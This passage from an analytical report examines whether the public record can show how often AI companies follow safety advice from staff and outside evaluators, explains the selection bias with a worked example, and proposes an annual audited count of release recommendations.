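| **External:** METR's advice on Anthropic's staff survey and other evidence | By May 2026 | METR expected Anthropic to revise the report | No better survey confirmed in METR's May review | METR | High for the advice, low for whether Anthropic carried it out |
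| **Internal:** concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra | By September 2026 | OpenAI cancelled the October launch | The model stayed unreleased | Press reports and a named executive | High for the decision, low for what staff recommended |
| **Internal:** testers' doubts about a GPT-4o update | April 2025 | OpenAI launched it | OpenAI began withdrawing it after three days | OpenAI | High for the doubts, low that anyone made a specific recommendation |
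| **Internal:** parental controls to switch off Meta's companion chatbots | By March 2024 | Allegedly refused by Zuckerberg; Meta disputes the state's account | Meta announced a pause in teenagers' access in January 2026 | Court filing | Moderate |
| **Internal:** two protections for artists in Microsoft's image generator | 2022 | Ignored, according to staff; addressed, according to Microsoft | Microsoft launched the tool in test countries | Staff accounts and an internal memo | High for the advice, low for the response |

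### Why these cases cannot yield a rate

The share of the table's seven rows in which a company did what its advisers wanted would mean very little, because one row contains 22 recommendations while another contains a vague doubt. More importantly, whether a case appears in the table depends on how the company responded.

Companies have good reason to publicise advice they followed. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI wrote that it reports outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant", and the company decides what is relevant. Staff, by contrast, have little reason to call a journalist about a recommendation that an executive accepted. Lawyers suing a company look for warnings it ignored and file the documents that help their case.

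The table fits this pattern. The two cases that come from a lawsuit and from former staff both involve advice a company allegedly refused. Most of the cases in which a company accepted advice come from reviews it had agreed to. The GPT-4o case is an exception because OpenAI itself described a warning it had failed to act on, though it did so after users had noticed the problem.

Simple arithmetic shows how large the distortion could be. Let *u* be the share of all advice that a company follows, *a* the chance that advice it followed becomes public, and *r* the chance that advice it did not follow becomes public. The public record will then suggest an uptake rate of:

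***ua* ÷ [*ua* + (1 − *u*)*r*]**

This equals the true rate only if *a* and *r* are equal, or if the company follows all or none of the advice. Suppose a company receives 1,000 recommendations and follows 700. It posts about 10% of the advice it followed and 2% of the rest. Leaks and lawsuits reveal 1% of the advice it followed and 10% of the rest, and none of these recommendations appear in the company's posts.

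| Evidence | Advice followed | Advice not followed | Apparent uptake rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The full register | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Company posts | 70 | 6 | 92% |
| Leaks and lawsuits | 7 | 30 | 19% |
| Both public sources | 77 | 36 | 68% |

The last figure is close to the true rate only because of the numbers chosen for the example. If staff leaked twice as much, the figure would fall to 56%, even though the company treated its advisers the same way. Collecting more cases would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this bias.

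Whether internal documents become public also depends on their subject. State attorneys general have sued Meta over harm to children, so its internal messages about teenagers are in court files. Advice about biological weapons is much less likely to become public this way, because the people who know about it have strong reasons to keep it secret and a court may seal it.

The public cases show that an AI company can answer outside recommendations one by one, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. They also show that safety concerns sometimes stop a launch, and that companies sometimes go ahead despite doubts that turn out to be right. But nobody can work out from these cases how often each happens, or which company listens most.

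### The smallest disclosure that would fix this

Outsiders need a count of all the advice, including the advice that neither the company nor its critics chose to publicise. A company could provide this once a year with four numbers:

- release recommendations made by its internal safety staff
- how many of those it carried out in time, meaning before the launch
- contested release recommendations
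- how many of the contested ones it carried out in time

Of the invented company's 40 recommendations, 12 concerned a release. Suppose eight of these were contested. Its whole disclosure could read: "12 made, 5 carried out in time; 8 contested, 1 carried out in time." The second pair of numbers shows that the company rarely changed its launch plans when its safety staff wanted something new.

Publishing only the first pair would remove the bias in the public record, but the company could still improve its figures by counting requests for work it had already scheduled. Standing recommendations can wait for a fuller report because they take longer to carry out and their results depend more on the time allowed.

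The count has to include models that the company never released. If OpenAI published these numbers only in its launch reports, the numbers would leave out any advice that led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company would get no credit for following that advice. A recommendation against releasing a model should count as carried out in time if the company cancels the launch and doesn't later release the same model without fixing the problem.

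A company would still decide what enters its register, so an outside assessor should add a sentence confirming the count. The assessor could choose 20 test reports at random, speak privately to ten members of the safety staff, and look for recommendations missing from the register. The company would also publish the number of any missing recommendations the assessor found. This might take one person a couple of weeks, and the assessor would not have to disclose any test results or describe any vulnerabilities.

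METR's access at Anthropic looks sufficient for this work. At OpenAI, the assessors would need a wider assignment, access to the relevant messages, and permission to publish the count without asking the company to confirm each conversation. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 and have not settled the details, so they could include the count in it. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators. The proposal could also include a common definition of a recommendation.

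Companies could reasonably object that, with only eight contested recommendations, a journalist might guess which launch the one success or one of the failures referred to. An annual total makes this harder than a separate figure for each launch. Companies could also object that readers would compare them even if one safety team asked for far more than another. Seeing the number of recommendations partly helps with this, because readers can tell that a perfect score on two requests shows very little.

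California could enforce the promise under an existing law, SB 53, which requires large developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks and forbids materially false statements about whether they have done so. If a company wrote the annual count into its framework and then failed to publish the numbers or falsified them, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.
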